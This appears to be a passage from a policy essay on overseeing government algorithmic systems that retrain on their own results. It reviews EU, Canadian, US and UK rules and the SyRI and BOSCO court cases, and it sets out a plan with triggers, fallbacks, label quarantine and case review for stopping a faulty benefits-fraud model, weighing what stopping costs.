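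Article 10 is a firmer basis for questioning periodic retraining. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for harmful bias, particularly where outputs affect later inputs. This duty applies even if the system doesn't keep learning after release, so an auditor can ask for a new examination each time the office assembles a training file.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what people overseeing a system must be able to do. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether reviewers catch errors, which could be done through blind review.

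Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. There is an exception for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 27* page says the assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so
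- the groups that the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they face
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and updates the assessment if the facts change. The article doesn't mention feedback, but an office could record it among the harms, for example by stating that inspections may concentrate on one group as the model is retrained.

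Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Recital 155, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as key to handling risks from systems that continue to learn. But the duty excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The provider may also depend on the deployer for evidence, and a provider that never sees appeal results can't tell that a court has rejected the labels.

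None of these five articles requires anyone to check whether a system's results have changed a budget or a law. A broad assessment under Article 27 might cover these changes, but an office could complete every item the article lists without considering them.

### Dates that apply in December 2026

The duties in Articles 14, 15 and 27 do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems discussed here, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not postpone Article 72, but that article covers the monitoring of compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, so it can have little effect before December 2027. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

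If an authority introduces a system before December 2027, the duties apply only once it significantly changes the design, or from 2 August 2030 at the latest. For example, a benefits office might launch a model in November 2027 and retrain it every January. If retraining doesn't count as a significant change, the office could train three new versions on its own results before the duties applied.

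An office that wants to know whether its model singles out an ethnic group needs data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The new Article 4a, which already applies, allows providers and deployers to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council included deployers partly because outputs can influence later inputs. They also stated that this part of the article creates no obligation to check for bias.

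The Act's ban on predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits has applied since February 2025.

### Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit. A department answers a questionnaire about how severe and reversible the system's effects could be, and the score places the system at one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision and the department must have a contingency plan. The questionnaire includes effects on communities as well as individuals, but the directive applies only to systems used in decisions about clients, so it does not cover a forecast that only guides a budget.

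Canadian departments must publish their assessments. By late 2025 they had published only a few dozen, while the country's register listed 409 AI systems. Many of those systems make no administrative decisions, so comparing the two numbers doesn't give the rate of compliance.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies have to test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these requirements, unless they had granted it a waiver.

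This duty to stop is clearer than Canada's, but an agency might argue that a score used only to select cases for review is not a principal basis for the final decision. The memorandum also applies to one system at a time and has no separate test for effects on later policy. Most of the public evidence on compliance comes from inventories that the agencies fill in themselves.

The United Kingdom relies more on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. In 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for central departments through policy rather than statute. Each record describes a tool and its place in a decision. It may also mention the tool's effects on policy, but it doesn't have to. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of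 MPs that examines government spending, found only 33 published records in January 2025, though the number has grown since.

Without a full list of British systems, nobody can say what share of them the records cover. In 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government does not centrally track the AI models its departments use.

Published records could also contain better information. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, propose a scorecard with 56 criteria, covering a system's data, model, code and wider use. They drew the criteria from earlier research and a group of experts, so the card is a checklist, with no evidence yet that it prevents harm. A shorter addition would let outsiders judge a feedback loop:

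- the date of the last retraining, and the share of labels from cases the model had selected
- the number of randomly selected cases, and the error rate among them
- the share of decisions that blind reviewers and tribunals found wrong
- any budget, target or law that the government justified with the system's results
- every suspension, with the reason for it and for the restart

### Courts that stopped or opened a system

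Courts can act where these rules do not apply. The Dutch system SyRI let authorities combine tax, benefits, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

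The court had no means of checking SyRI's predictions, so it did not find that they were wrong. The secrecy therefore counted against the government. The ruling went further than the Australian tribunal's decisions on single debts, because it removed the legal basis for every use of the system. The government did not appeal. But the law had been in place since 2014, and the judgment did not affect the separate childcare-benefit model.

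In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio, a transparency group, should have access to the source code of BOSCO. Electricity companies use this government program to check which customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio had asked for the code after finding that the program refused people who were entitled to the discount. The government objected, citing intellectual property and security. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so the judgment shows that freedom-of-information law can apply to programs that the AI Act's definition would probably exclude.

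Source code would reveal less about a system that learns. An outsider could read how the program fits a model, but would also need the training data, or a detailed description of it, to tell whether earlier scores had shaped the labels.

### A plan for stopping

An office should write its stopping plan before it starts using a system, when nobody yet has savings or a reputation to protect. The conditions for stopping should rely on evidence that the system does not control. A rise in the model's measured precision is useless as evidence if reviewers approve whatever the model flags.

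Suppose a large benefits office cuts 20,000 payments a year after its model flags them, and has promised that no more than 5 per cent of those cuts will be wrong. Every three months, blind reviewers check 100 cuts chosen at random. The office could agree to stop if they find 11 or more wrongful cuts. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the office would stop needlessly about once in 22 years. If the rate had risen to 15 per cent, each check would have a 90 per cent chance of triggering a stop.

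| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| Blind reviewers find at least 11 wrongful cuts among 100 | Stop cutting payments on the basis of flags |
| A court or tribunal rejects the method, not just one result | Stop every decision that relies on the method |
| One group's share of inspections rises after two successive retrainings, but its error rate in the random sample does not | Stop retraining and investigate |
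| The office carries out fewer random inspections than it planned | Stop retraining until it has caught up |
| A supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the last version the office tested |

The responses differ because an office can stop some activities while continuing others. For example, it can halt retraining but keep using scores, or halt payment cuts but keep retraining a test version. It should stop the most harmful action first. Shutting down only the software would leave earlier payment cuts in place, and debt collectors would keep collecting.

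Any reviewer should be able to put a single case on hold. A named official with no savings target should have the power to suspend the whole system. Once a trigger occurs, that official could have five working days to suspend the system or publish the reasons for continuing. If the official does neither, the system should stop automatically. In Australia, 56 days passed between the Solicitor-General's advice that income averaging was unlawful and the end of debts based solely on it. Under this rule, the delay would have required a published explanation. Someone else should approve the restart, so that the official who stopped the system isn't pressed to reverse the decision quickly.

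If the office stops using the model, it needs a fallback that works the next morning. Article 15 allows providers to use backup or fail-safe plans but does not require them. An earlier version of the model is a poor substitute if it learned from the same faulty labels. The office could inspect claims at random or follow a short published rule, and random inspections would also supply clean data for a replacement model. Staff should practise the fallback for a day or two each year, because people who have worked only from a ranked list may not know how to choose cases without one.

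Quarantine keeps the affected records out of future training without destroying them. It should start from the earliest date the fault could have begun, not the date somebody noticed it. If the office finds in June 2028 that labels have been wrong since January 2027, it has to mark every label from those 18 months and every model version trained on any of them. It should also correct fields that the decisions changed, such as inspection counts, and notify any other agency that received the data.

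The office should keep the old scores even if it never trains on them again, because affected people may need them to prove their case. But Article 4a requires the office to delete sensitive data collected for a bias check once it has corrected the bias, so it should save the results of the check before deleting the data.

The last step is to review past decisions without waiting for people to appeal. In those 18 months, the office would have cut 30,000 payments. If 15 per cent of the cuts were wrong, 4,500 households would be owed money. If 2 per cent of all those affected appealed and all 600 appeals succeeded, at least 3,900 households would still have no redress. A reviewer who checked eight files a day for 220 days a year would finish 1,760, so the full review would take 17 reviewers about a year. The office should suspend debt collection in all 30,000 cases when the review starts, and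 check the households that lost the largest share of their income first.

The review should also cover policies, because rules that the model's results helped to justify stay in force after the model is switched off. The office should list every budget request, target and law that cited the model's figures, and send corrected figures to the ministry and parliament.

### What stopping costs

Stopping can harm people who benefit from a system and let real errors continue. The large office cuts about 400 payments a week. At an error rate of 15 per cent, 340 of those cuts are right and 60 are wrong. Suppose its model finds overpayments three times as efficiently as random checks, about the advantage the UK's Department for Work and Pensions reports for its advances model. If the office switched to random checks and made no wrongful cuts, it would spare 60 households a week, but it would make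 only about 113 correct cuts and miss about 227 overpayments that it now catches.

On these figures, stopping is worthwhile if a wrongful cut does at least 3.8 times as much harm as an overpayment that continues. Many people would put the ratio much higher, because a family that can't pay its rent may lose its home, while the office can often recover an overpayment later. But a long pause lets overpayments grow into debts that poor families will struggle to repay. The office should publish the ratio it uses and limit the length of the pause.

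If the fault affects only claims with irregular earnings, the office may be able to take those out of the model and continue with the rest. A partial stop is risky if nobody yet knows the cause, since the same labels may have affected other groups. It is safer to stop all payment cuts first, then resume them for each group once the random sample shows that the group's error rate is acceptable.

A system that directs help needs a different default. The Colorado trial suggested that a risk score helped child-protection teams prevent injuries, so a county that withdrew its score overnight might endanger some children. The 2025 pause in the American famine-warning network left gaps in its data. An office that has to stop such a system should keep helping the people already selected, continue collecting data, and have staff choose new cases, with extra time for each.
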